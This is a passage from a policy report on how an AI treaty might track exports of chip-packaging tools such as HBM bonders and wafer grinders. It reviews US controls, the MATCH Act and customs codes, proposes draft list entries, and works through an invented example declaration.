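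NSG participants already license sales of the nuclear equipment listed in Annex II, so officials can check their companies' reports against those licences. For bonders, a government would probably have to create a new legal duty to report, and it would have no licences to compare with the reports.

### The November 2026 rule on packaging firms

The United States has recently expanded its controls on the packaging business, though it tracks chips rather than machines. A Commerce Department interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mostly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. It also tightens the rules for foundries and for contractors that package and test chips for other companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

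A contractor that packages advanced processors now needs a licence to transfer certain chips anywhere in the world unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of countries that Washington favours can become authorized. Israeli designers cannot, so they face immediate disruption unless the department has already approved them. The rule also leaves contractors fewer ways to show that an advanced-looking chip is not in the controlled class.

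To comply with the American rule, a packaging plant has to know whose chips it is handling. That information would be very useful to a treaty inspector, who would otherwise see only that the plant owns twenty bonders and have to guess what they join. But the plant reports to the US government, and only when it needs a licence or has to prove that it doesn't. The rule also depends on the plant obeying American law, and a government running a secret packaging line would not apply for a licence to move its own chips.

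### What customs files show

Unlicensed machines still go through customs. Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a set of codes maintained by the World Customs Organization. Heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductors and flat-panel displays. Governments publish trade figures at the six-digit level, where the heading has only five subdivisions:

- 8486.10: machines for making silicon crystals and wafers
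- 8486.20: machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits
- 8486.30: machines for making flat-panel displays
- 8486.40: machines for making masks, for assembling chips, and for handling wafers and chips
- 8486.90: parts and accessories

Bonders fall under 8486.40, along with wire bonders, which attach fine metal wires to cheap chips of all kinds and sell in far larger numbers, and robots that carry wafers around a factory. A grinder could fall under 8486.10 or 8486.20, depending on whether officials see it as a machine for making wafers or for making chips. If published figures show South Korea exporting 300 machines under 8486.40 to Malaysia in a month, a reader cannot tell whether any of them can stack HBM. Some governments add their own digits to the codes, but even these finer codes tend to group several kinds of bonder together.

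Unit prices can help identify the equipment, because a thermocompression bonder costs many times as much as a wire bonder. An analyst who saw a few very expensive machines going to a country with no declared packaging industry might reasonably ask about them. But a large shipment usually includes both cheap and expensive equipment, and published quantities are often missing or given by weight.

The customs forms behind these figures normally give the exporter's name, the recipient, the value and a description of the goods. A Korean official with access to them could look up Hanmi's shipments by company name and would hardly need the tariff code. These forms are probably the best existing source for a declaration, and governments could use them to check what toolmakers reported. But they need not include a serial number or how precisely the machine places a chip, and the recipient listed may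 be a distributor or a freight company rather than the factory. Governments also usually keep company-level customs data confidential, so some would need to change their laws before sharing it with an international body.

A dedicated code for advanced bonders would help, as separate codes for the most traded chemicals have helped the OPCW. But the World Customs Organization revises its codes only every five or six years, and the edition that takes effect in 2028 is already settled, so a new international code probably could not take effect before the 2030s. Supplier states could add their own national digits to the existing codes much sooner, and because there are so few of these states, they could agree to use the same definition.

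### What Wassenaar Arrangement members tell one another

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the closest thing to an NSG for ordinary high-technology goods. Its 42 members agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use items, and each decides for itself which sales to allow. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, where most of the companies in the table have their headquarters.

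Members also exchange information about their dual-use exports, but they share much less than a declaration scheme would require. For most listed items, a member sends the others a summary twice a year of the licences it has refused. For a shorter list of sensitive items, it reports each refusal within 60 days and gives totals for the licences it has granted or the goods it has shipped. These reports cover only sales to countries outside the Arrangement. If Japan sells a listed machine to South Korea, it does not report the sale to the other members, because South Korea is also a member.

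Bonders would not appear in these exchanges anyway, because they are not on the common list and members have no refusals to report. Adding them would require consensus among all 42 members, including Russia. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, agreeing on new entries has been so hard that several other members have adopted matching national controls outside the Arrangement.

Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and China are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. This matters more for bonders than for most chip-making equipment, because ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa are headquartered in Singapore and Besi builds in Malaysia. Even if the Arrangement listed bonders, much of the trade would start in countries with no duty to report to it. Its meetings could still be a good place to draft definitions, since its technical experts have written entries for chip-making equipment before. But the buyers of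 packaging tools, above all China, would have no part in writing the definitions, which was the Group of 77's complaint about the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

### The MATCH Act

Supplier states are now arguing about much more forceful coordination. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a US bill that would press allies to copy American controls on chip-making equipment, and would extend American rules to the companies of allies that refused. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

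The MATCH Act responds to a difference between American and allied practice. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do, often with full-time staff on site. It adds that Washington had not substantively updated its controls on chip-making equipment since December 2024.

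The bill has two main parts. The first would bar exporters from selling the equipment it covers to any plant in China or certain other countries, except existing plants owned by foreign companies. The second would bar them from selling almost anything to the factories it covers.

**Equipment.** The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) lists certain lithography, etching and coating machines, including those that etch and coat through-silicon vias, the vertical wiring in an HBM stack. It also presumes that everything in 3B001, 3B002 (test equipment) and 3B993 is covered. The presumption does not extend to 3B991. The text does not mention bonders or thinning tools, though officials could add a bonder if they found that no country of concern made a comparable machine in high volume.

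The committee then narrowed this part. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that a recent amendment left immersion lithography machines as the only equipment under a countrywide ban. If that change becomes law, China's packaging plants could keep buying bonders unless the second part covered the plants themselves.

The part of the bill about factories could affect bonders far more, because it does not depend on the type of machine. In the original text, it applies to any item that American rules reach or could be made to reach. That includes foreign goods containing chips made with American technology, which must cover practically every modern bonder. The bill names five Chinese companies, which Tom's Hardware lists as SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. CXMT makes the kind of memory chips that go into HBM, and it is not among the three that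 Tom's Hardware describes as already on the Entity List.

The original definition of a covered factory includes plants that the named companies own or control, and plants belonging to any firm that has a joint venture or development agreement with them. A contractor that packaged processors for Huawei under such an agreement could need a licence for every new bonder.

The deadlines have also changed. The original bill gave allies 150 days to match American controls, and press reports in November were still quoting that figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the committee's version, allows 240 days and one extension of up to 60 days. It also replaces a flat policy of refusing licences with a presumption of refusal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the sponsor offered in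 June for the annual defence bill, keeps the 240 days and requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the equipment list. A Senate version, gentler in tone, would have the U.S. Congress declare that a diplomatic agreement, supported by positive incentives, is the best and most sustainable route.

### European opposition and the defence bill

By July the act looked likely to join the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office. The defence bill almost always passes, so this greatly improved the act's chances and alarmed the Dutch government. In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it". He said his main priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly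 opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an obvious interest in the quarrel, but IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) also reports that the Dutch formally rejected the act, and adds that they prefer to decide licences case by case.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said Europe's existing controls had no leakage.

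The bill advanced anyway. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in early December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the final defence package. Negotiators had made few changes, but they had softened the maintenance rules so that companies would need American permission to service restricted equipment instead of facing a complete ban. Congress had yet to publish the final text or vote on it.

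The dispute could both help and hinder a declaration scheme. European governments might prefer declarations, which would not stop their companies' sales to China. Sales to China made up 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. But the dispute is over how to deny equipment to China, and an AI treaty would need China's cooperation. If the treaty's list of machines looked like the American control list, Beijing could well suspect that its declarations would help Washington find the next factory to cut off.

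If it passes, the MATCH Act would also create new records by requiring US officials to review the key equipment and the key Chinese factories every year and report the results to Congress. The nuclear annexes have no comparable routine, although the Act's requirement would end after five years. The June version would let officials keep the reports confidential.

The maintenance rules might produce the most useful information. A company that applies to service a machine has to say where the machine is, even if it sold the machine long before the law existed. Export declarations would begin only when a treaty took effect, so they would not cover those older machines. Whether the maintenance records included many bonders would depend on the final definitions of covered equipment and factories.

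## What AI treaty proposals ask for, and the dispute over the nuclear model

Published plans for an AI treaty cover chips in great detail, but have much less on the machines that make them. They usually mention packaging tools briefly or not at all. Where the plans do cover equipment, they tend to have an international authority approve each sale rather than only receive a report of it.

### What the draft treaty would do with a bonder

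The most specific proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters want to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, and offer it as an illustration rather than finished law. The treaty's verification body is called the International Superintelligence Agency.

Article II defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. Its examples include "advanced-packaging equipment", and a note leaves the full list to an unwritten annex. Under Article VI, the agency would monitor the production of HBM and processors, the testing, packaging and assembly that follow, and key inputs. Any plant the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

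Article VI also bans any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment unless the agency authorises and tracks it. The agency would normally approve chip sales within or between member states. Equipment sales would carry no presumption of approval, even between members, and the agency would first assess the risk that the buyer's country would divert the machines or leave the treaty. The agency would normally refuse sales to buyers outside the treaty.

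If Hanmi wanted to sell six bonders to a packaging plant in Malaysia, the agency would decide whether to allow the sale, rather than receive a report afterwards. Hanmi would also need authorisation to sell the same machines to SK hynix at home, a sale that an export declaration would not cover. The agency would learn more, but governments would be giving an international body control over where a major industry could expand.

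The definition depends on what a machine is used for, which leaves a gap for bonders. Article VI does not restrict sales between members of equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips, so a buyer who said the six bonders were for phone processors could presumably take delivery without the agency being told. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a machine that only stacks memory, since an HBM stack is only a component of an AI chip. The annex would have to settle both points.

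The draft is much more specific about the chips. Member states would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the AI chips in every cluster above a small size, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips so that the agency could observe the move. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states would both coordinate the route and receipt with the agency. Apart from the advance notice, this is close to an export declaration with confirmation by the importer. For machines, the text requires tracking but leaves the method to the annexes, so drafters could start with the chip rules if they wanted to cover packaging tools.

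The draft would also make technical definitions easier to update than the IAEA's annexes. The new agency's staff could propose a change, and its fifteen-member council could adopt the change by majority vote if members did not reach consensus within 24 hours. But the Additional Protocol's amendment procedure also looks fairly quick on paper, and no state has used it.

The draft would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern about a suspicious shipment and five days to clarify the matter, whereas the Additional Protocol allows 60 days to confirm an import. If the answer was unsatisfactory, a majority of the council could order an inspection, and the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft also lets members sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort, if they have credible evidence of a prohibited project. Clerical errors like those common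 in the OPCW's trade records could therefore be dangerous, and the verification body would need to rule them out before anyone treated a missing bonder as evidence.

### Registers, custody records and shared controls

Scher and Thiergart propose that key firms in the chip supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier, which would choose the firms by studying current bottlenecks. They also suggest a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer of components and how they store them. A chain of custody for a bonder would track the machine from the toolmaker to a distributor, then to a factory and any later owner, which an export declaration would not do. But the firms would keep the records themselves, and a firm with something to hide could falsify them.

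They single out for tracking the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They refer to packaging only indirectly. After noting that fewer than twenty facilities fabricate advanced AI chips, they add in brackets that the chips go through further development before they reach data centres.

The members would apply shared export controls to an agreed list of countries. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such an arrangement could survive a member's later decision to break it.

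They also set a high standard for verification. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars, and want checks that make cheating far more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Export declarations for bonders could not do that alone, because a government with billions to spend could try to build its own machines. Scher and Thiergart accept that weaker measures can be useful in combination, and declarations would have to be justified as part of such a combination.

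Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to the idea of export declarations. In an appendix, he imagines a treaty in which states give an international organisation the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. He uses the example to show that inspectors could check such declarations mainly with methods that have already worked for nuclear weapons, and says it is not a policy suggestion.

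He then considers how a government might make chips in secret. It could under-report what its declared machines produce, hide extra machines in a declared plant, or build a secret plant. To detect the last two, Baker would have inspectors monitor purchases of chip-making machines and materials, partly by tracking suppliers' sales. A sale that did not match the buyer's declarations could point to a hidden machine or plant.

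Under Baker's treaty, states would report the equipment they own, and export declarations would add what they sell abroad. Together, these reports would provide the running count of equipment that the IAEA's staff wanted in 1992 and did not get. Baker also proposes that inspectors watch old chip-making machines being destroyed, so that nobody could claim to have scrapped a machine and then use it elsewhere. His sketch covers chip fabrication plants and does not discuss bonders or grinders, though a government could report those in the same way.

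Baker tentatively considers this system highly reliable because he counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. Monitoring suppliers' sales is only one of many measures in those layers, so his assessment does not apply to a treaty that relied mostly on export declarations.

Other proposals pay less attention to equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. None involves reporting trade in equipment, partly because the paper focuses on how countries use large numbers of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of top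 AI chips only to states found to comply with international safeguards. It lists wafers, design software, lithography machines and advanced optics as chokepoints in chip production, but not packaging tools.

Some of these proposals share an author, so they aren't fully independent of one another. Scher co-wrote two of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders wrote the book that the draft treaty accompanies. Baker wrote one of the others and led the work on another. The proposals barely mention packaging, but that may only reflect what a few researchers chose to study, so it is weak evidence that bonders aren't worth tracking.

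### Reporting by AI companies

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how long it would take.

One of these tools is the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, the forerunner of today's export declarations. Krawec rates an AI version as moderately feasible, but in hers the reports would come from AI developers, not supplier states. Developers would publish information such as summaries of their computing use or safety test results, much as they already publish documents describing new models. They have some reasons to do this, including the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Her rating is therefore little evidence of whether South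 Korea would tell an international body where Hanmi's bonders had gone.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because they require a central organisation with the power to demand them, and no such organisation exists. Under this proposal, data centres would list all their equipment for a verification body. Export declarations for packaging tools have the same problem as inventories.

Krawec's most feasible suggestion is a public database modelled on the one that IAEA analysts use to collect news, research papers and company announcements. The IAEA's system gathers new items automatically twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. The AI version would include shipping information on computing hardware. Researchers could build it without any government's permission, and if they added toolmakers' announcements and published trade figures, a future verification body could compare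 the data with governments' declarations. The database would miss many sales, though, because toolmakers don't announce every order and customs codes lump bonders together with other machines.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for governing AI, and Ian Stewart argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that the IAEA model may not be the best one for regulating it. According to Krawec, critics often cite general differences between the two fields in technology, enforceability and the role of states.

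The difference in technology is a serious problem for an agency that would have to judge AI models, because inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Export declarations avoid much of this difficulty because they concern machines. Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, which makes chip-making easier to monitor in that respect. But part of the objection still applies to bonders, which also have many uses and whose use, unlike uranium enrichment, would probably leave no distinctive traces.

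The IAEA deals with governments, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI, so an agency that oversaw AI development would need some way to reach those companies. This difference matters less for export declarations, because governments already collect nuclear export reports from private companies and could do the same for a dozen toolmakers.

Enforcement is a problem for both ideas. Declarations might be easier to start, but they would achieve little if the verification body could not follow up when a machine went missing.

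The nuclear record suggests that a verification body would often need intelligence as well as declarations. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. None of the four investigations began mainly because of the IAEA's ordinary procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers from the Security Council. Almost all of these cases involved countries without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are not a fair test of export declarations.

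*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds a similar weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under that treaty until defectors exposed it, which the study attributes to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Export declarations are a little better protected against false self-reporting, because the exporting country reports on the buyer.

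A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and strategy, argues that computing clusters are easier to monitor than biology. This is a good reason to think a treaty could verify something about AI, but it does not show that inspectors could find a packaging line, which would use less power than a large data centre and look much like any other electronics factory.

A proposal from Uppsala, Sweden, would model the new body on the OPCW instead of the IAEA. That would suit packaging tools in one way, since the OPCW also deals with goods that have large civilian markets. But a treaty would have to avoid the mismatched trade reports that the OPCW receives.

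### When suppliers are also under inspection

An exporter's report is valuable because the seller usually has less reason than the buyer to hide a sale. That assumption is less safe for packaging tools than it was for nuclear equipment. The United States and China, which other countries would most want to check, both have their own toolmakers. South Korea, the main supplier of bonders for HBM, is also home to some of the largest users of those bonders.

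Export declarations from South Korea and Japan would reassure the United States more than China, because both countries are American allies. If the United States wanted to equip a secret packaging plant, it could ask them to leave some machines out of their reports, and China would have little reason to trust that they would refuse. Washington would have fewer doubts about their reports of sales to China, since neither government has much interest in helping China hide a plant.

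China could reasonably ask for a way to correct the imbalance, such as letting the verification body visit Korean and Japanese toolmakers and compare their serial numbers and shipping records with the governments' reports. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA only a limited right to do this at factories that make nuclear equipment, so an AI treaty would have to go further.

They would also need to consider toolmakers when choosing members. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate the agreement. That would presumably include South Korea, but might leave out Austria and Malaysia, where companies build bonders. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, the centre of advanced packaging, as a state, and China would object to its joining as one. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's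 nuclear sites under a special arrangement, so an AI treaty might use a similar one.

The proposals differ on who would settle disputes. The draft treaty gives each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council one of the fifteen votes on the agency's council, but no veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote on whether its own factories should receive new bonders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, instead starts with a council of only the United States and China, each of which would verify the other independently. Both proposals would require someone to judge the risk that a buyer might leave the treaty, which a declaration scheme would not. If the council refused China's purchases on those grounds, Beijing would probably see little difference from American export controls.

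Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. The MIRI researchers concede that governments still lack the political will for their full agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. By early December 2026, government talks had produced little beyond the US-China dialogue and the treaty to set up a cooperation body. Neither caps computing power or calls on governments to report chip-making equipment.

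Export declarations could fit into such an early stage. Baker's history offers some support for starting small, since he finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. As a first step for packaging tools, South Korea and Japan could report their exports of bonders to a body that both Washington and Beijing had helped set up. Neither power would have to rely on the other's reports, although China would have to rely on those of two American allies.

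## A declared-exports list for bonders and thinning tools, worked through

A first list of packaging tools could have three entries: thermocompression bonders, hybrid bonders and thinning tools. The draft below is this report's own illustration, and no government or treaty author has proposed it. The limits it sets for each tool come from comparing toolmakers' published specifications. Engineers who build or use the machines would no doubt want to change some of these limits.

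### Why the purpose of a tool is a poor test

A toolmaker could avoid a test like the nuclear list's "especially designed or prepared" by pointing to a bonder's other uses. Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025) reports that Hanmi sells a bonder for HBM stacks of up to sixteen layers. Hanmi could market the same hardware as a general-purpose chip stacker.

With most tools, even an honest toolmaker would struggle to apply the test. The thermocompression bonder in Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* can stack chips or set them side by side. Besi stores the bonding instructions, or recipe, separately from each machine's settings, so a factory can copy a recipe from one bonder to another. A buyer could presumably package server processors one month and stack memory the next by changing the recipe and perhaps the part that holds the chip. Nobody could tell from the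 bonder as shipped which use the buyer intended.

Thinning tools are even less specific to AI chip packaging. DISCO says its DGP8762 grinder and polisher can also thin silicon carbide, a hard material common in power electronics, if it has a stronger motor.

The draft entries therefore use measurable properties, as the NSG's dual-use list does. An official can check most of them against a data sheet without asking what the customer plans to make. But the list will also include many machines that have nothing to do with AI.

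### Thermocompression bonders

The draft entry covers a machine that places chips on a wafer, an interposer or other chips, and that:

- places them with an error of 3 micrometres or less
- has a head that can heat the chip to at least 200 °C
- loads and aligns chips automatically, at a rated speed of at least 100 an hour

The list covers a bonder whether it finishes the joint or only tacks the chip in place, because memory can be stacked either way (Garrou 2018, *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3*).

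The accuracy limit falls between the placement errors of thermocompression bonders and ordinary flip-chip bonders. Besi's thermocompression bonder has an error of 2 micrometres, as does the one that ASMPT (2026) describes as proven for sixteen-layer HBM. Ordinary flip-chip bonders, which place chips face down on solder bumps for many kinds of products, are faster and less precise. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* describes one with an error of 5 micrometres that can place up to 10,000 chips an hour.

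That gap is closing. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX* describes a newer flip-chip bonder that is accurate to 4 micrometres, and one more improvement of the same size would bring ordinary machines to the limit. The heating condition should still exclude many of them, because their solder is melted in a separate oven. But someone would have to review the limit regularly, which nobody has managed to do for the nuclear annexes.

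The treaty would also have to specify how to measure the error. Besi states the accuracy of its thermocompression bonder "@ 3 sigma", which normally means that about 997 placements in 1,000 fall within the limit. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* gives a "global" accuracy of 5 micrometres for another machine. A bonder may do better than its global figure when it aligns each chip to nearby marks, so a toolmaker that wanted to avoid reporting could quote the worse number.

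Accuracy alone would be a bad test because it would also catch laboratory tools. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* lists a laboratory bonder with a thermocompression mode and an alignment accuracy of 0.5 micrometres, which is more precise than the production machines from Besi and ASMPT. That bonder is semi-automatic, so the conditions on automatic loading and speed should exclude it. The conditions would still cover a production bonder that a contractor bought for server processors or graphics chips, and such purchases would probably be the most common false alarms.

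The entry could miss tools for mass reflow, SK hynix's method of melting all the solder in a stack at once. Moon, Kim and colleagues used this method to make working stacks of eight memory chips. If the machine that placed the chips had no heated head, its exporter would not have to declare it.

A hidden plant might even use an ordinary flip-chip bonder. According to an article in Chip Scale Review (2026) by an engineer at the packaging company ASE, solder bumps are typically 40 to 100 micrometres apart and soldered joints can tolerate modest misalignment, so a 4-micrometre error might be acceptable. Very thin chips would be harder to handle, since Besi's data sheet for its flip-chip bonder starts at a chip thickness of 50 micrometres, whereas the company offers its thermocompression bonder for thinner chips on request. The treaty could close this gap by dropping the heating condition and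 raising the limit to 5 micrometres, but then states would have to declare bonders used to make a huge range of everyday electronics.

### Hybrid bonders

Hybrid bonders need their own entry because they place chips at room temperature and would fail the heating condition. The draft covers a machine that joins chips or wafers without solder, and that either:

- places chips with an error of 0.5 micrometres or less, at a rated speed of at least 100 an hour, or
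- aligns whole 300-millimetre wafers to within 0.2 micrometres

Current machines are well inside both limits. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* describes a chip bonder that is accurate to 0.1 micrometres and can handle chips as thin as 25 micrometres. Chip Scale Review describes an EV Group machine that aligns whole wafers to within 0.05 micrometres. The margin should be wide enough to include a less refined machine from a new toolmaker.

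The draft uses "without solder" instead of "copper to copper" because other metals can work too. In the same issue of Chip Scale Review, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe joining chips by pressing and heating gold-coated pads 8 micrometres apart. A definition based on copper would exclude a machine built for that method.

Many buyers of hybrid bonders would have ordinary reasons to want one. Applied Materials promotes Kinex, the hybrid bonding system it developed with Besi, for photonics (chips that handle light) and microdisplays as well as processors and memory. *Next-Generation Hybrid Bonding System* (2024) announced the delivery of a Besi hybrid bonder to NHanced Semiconductors, a small American contractor. The plant that received it makes prototypes and small production runs, and the company's specialities include photonics and microfluidics (moving tiny amounts of liquid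 through a chip). An export declaration for that machine would have been routine. But NHanced also packages chips side by side and in stacks, so an inspector could not rule out AI work from the company's description of itself.

Whole-wafer bonders would cause more false alarms, since flash memory makers use them. They also suit HBM less well. *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that HBM stacks require chip-by-chip placement because it lets manufacturers test chips first and use only good ones. The first version of the list could reasonably leave out whole-wafer machines and add them if memory makers changed their methods.

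The thermocompression entry would matter more at first because HBM4 still uses solder bumps, as the title of Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* suggests. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that JEDEC, which sets the HBM standard, is considering raising the maximum stack height from about 775 to about 900 micrometres. That would leave more room for solder and could delay mass use of hybrid bonding by about five years. Hanmi aims to have its own hybrid bonder in HBM production in 2029 or 2030.

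A hidden plant would probably also start with solder. The ASE engineer notes that hybrid bonding needs extremely clean surfaces and near-perfect alignment, while many existing packaging plants can already work with small solder bumps. ASE sells packaging that uses these bumps, so he has a reason to favour them, but the Lincoln Laboratory engineers also say hybrid bonding is hard to manufacture.

### Thinning tools

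The draft entry covers machines that automatically grind or polish 300-millimetre wafers and can make them 50 micrometres thick or less. That limit is roughly the height available for each layer of a sixteen-chip HBM4 stack. Leading tools can make wafers much thinner. DISCO says its DGP8761 thins them to less than 25 micrometres, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Seimitsu, whose brand name is Accretech, says its *Polish Grinder* reaches 15 micrometres in mass production.

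This entry would cause the most false alarms. Accretech also offers cleaning systems for wafers that carry image sensors and display drivers. Arizona State University's *Silicon Wafer Grinder 200/300mm* describes a research machine that grinds, dry-polishes and mounts thin wafers, and that machine might well meet the definition. Adding a minimum speed would not help much, because image-sensor factories need fast grinders too.

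Even the thickness a grinder can reach is hard to pin down. C2MI's *Accretech PG3000 RM* lists a grinder in a Canadian packaging laboratory that thins wafers to 50 micrometres, or to 75 if they carry one common type of solder bump. Accretech claims 15 micrometres for the same family of machines. If the limit were 40 micrometres, the toolmaker might report this grinder while the laboratory, in good faith, considered it exempt.

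Two machines of the same model can also be equipped differently. CAE Online's *Used DISCO DGP 8761 #9101537 for sale* describes a second-hand DISCO thin-wafer grinder that lacks the non-contact handling system because, according to the dealer, it is "not for thin-wafer" work. A new owner might be able to add the missing parts later. The treaty should therefore count what a model can do with any option its maker sells, not just what is fitted at export.

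The entry would still miss some ways of thinning memory. A plant could grind wafers to 60 micrometres on an unlisted machine and remove the remaining excess silicon with chemicals. A higher JEDEC height limit would also help an evader. Sixteen layers in 900 micrometres would have about 56 micrometres each, so the chips could be slightly thicker and a less capable grinder might be good enough.

### One invented declaration

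The declaration below uses the IAEA's imaginary countries and two invented companies. Northgate Machines, in Ruritania, has sold six thermocompression bonders to Harbour Packaging in Exportania. The first four fields come from the Additional Protocol. The other four would be compulsory additions, though the IAEA's guidelines already suggest giving serial numbers where appropriate.

| Field | Entry |
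|---|---|
| Identity | Automatic thermocompression bonder, made by Northgate Machines, 8 Mill Road, Ruritania |
| Quantity | 6 |
| Location of intended use | Building 4, 12 Quay Street, Port Anselm, Exportania |
| Date of export | 14 February 2030 |
| Model | NM-300, with thin-chip option |
| Serial numbers | NM3-0412 to NM3-0417 |
| End user | Harbour Packaging, which will operate the machines itself |
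| Resale notice | Harbour must give 30 days' notice before selling, lending or moving any machine |

All six bonders fit in one entry because the IAEA format lets a state group items of the same type that go to the same destination. The format also has a reference column that links a new entry to an earlier one. If Harbour later sold a bonder, Exportania could cite the original entry in its notice, and the verification body could trace the machine to its next owner.

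The resale notice would fill the gap that the Additional Protocol leaves when a buyer resells an item. The advertisement for the used DISCO grinder shows that someone has bought it, but not who or in which country. However, a notice would depend on the buyer's cooperation, and a company supplying a secret plant would probably not send one.

### Following the six bonders

Northgate reports the sale to Ruritania's export authority by 15 April, fifteen days after the end of the quarter. Officials compare the report with the customs file, which confirms that Northgate sent a shipment to Harbour but does not give serial numbers. They send the declaration to the verification body on 22 May, eight days before the deadline.

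Suppose the treaty also requires importers to report bonders. Exportania files a report for the same quarter, and the verification body's software matches five of the six serial numbers. NM3-0415 is missing. At this point a clerical error is the most likely explanation, so the body asks Exportania to check.

If the treaty copies the Protocol's sixty-day limit for confirming an import, the answer might arrive in late July. Exportania says Harbour moved NM3-0415 to a second plant and forgot to give notice. The verification body asks for proof, then requests a visit to both addresses. On 1 September, inspectors visit, read the serial numbers and shipping papers, and find all six bonders where Exportania says they are.

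The visit establishes where the bonders are, but not what they have been joining. Records from the machines might partly show this. Besi, for instance, offers software that tracks individual components, and a similar log could show how many chips Northgate's bonders had placed and in what arrangement. Harbour would have good reason to object, since the same records could reveal its customers' designs. A dishonest operator could also delete or alter the records.

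Timing is another weakness. If NM3-0415 started work on 1 April, ran 70 percent of the time and placed 1,000 memory chips an hour, it would have placed about 2.6 million by 1 September. That is enough for roughly 27,000 AI chips with eight twelve-chip stacks each, or 16,000 if only 60 percent of the stacks worked. Shorter deadlines for bonders would be worth the extra paperwork.

### How many declarations to expect

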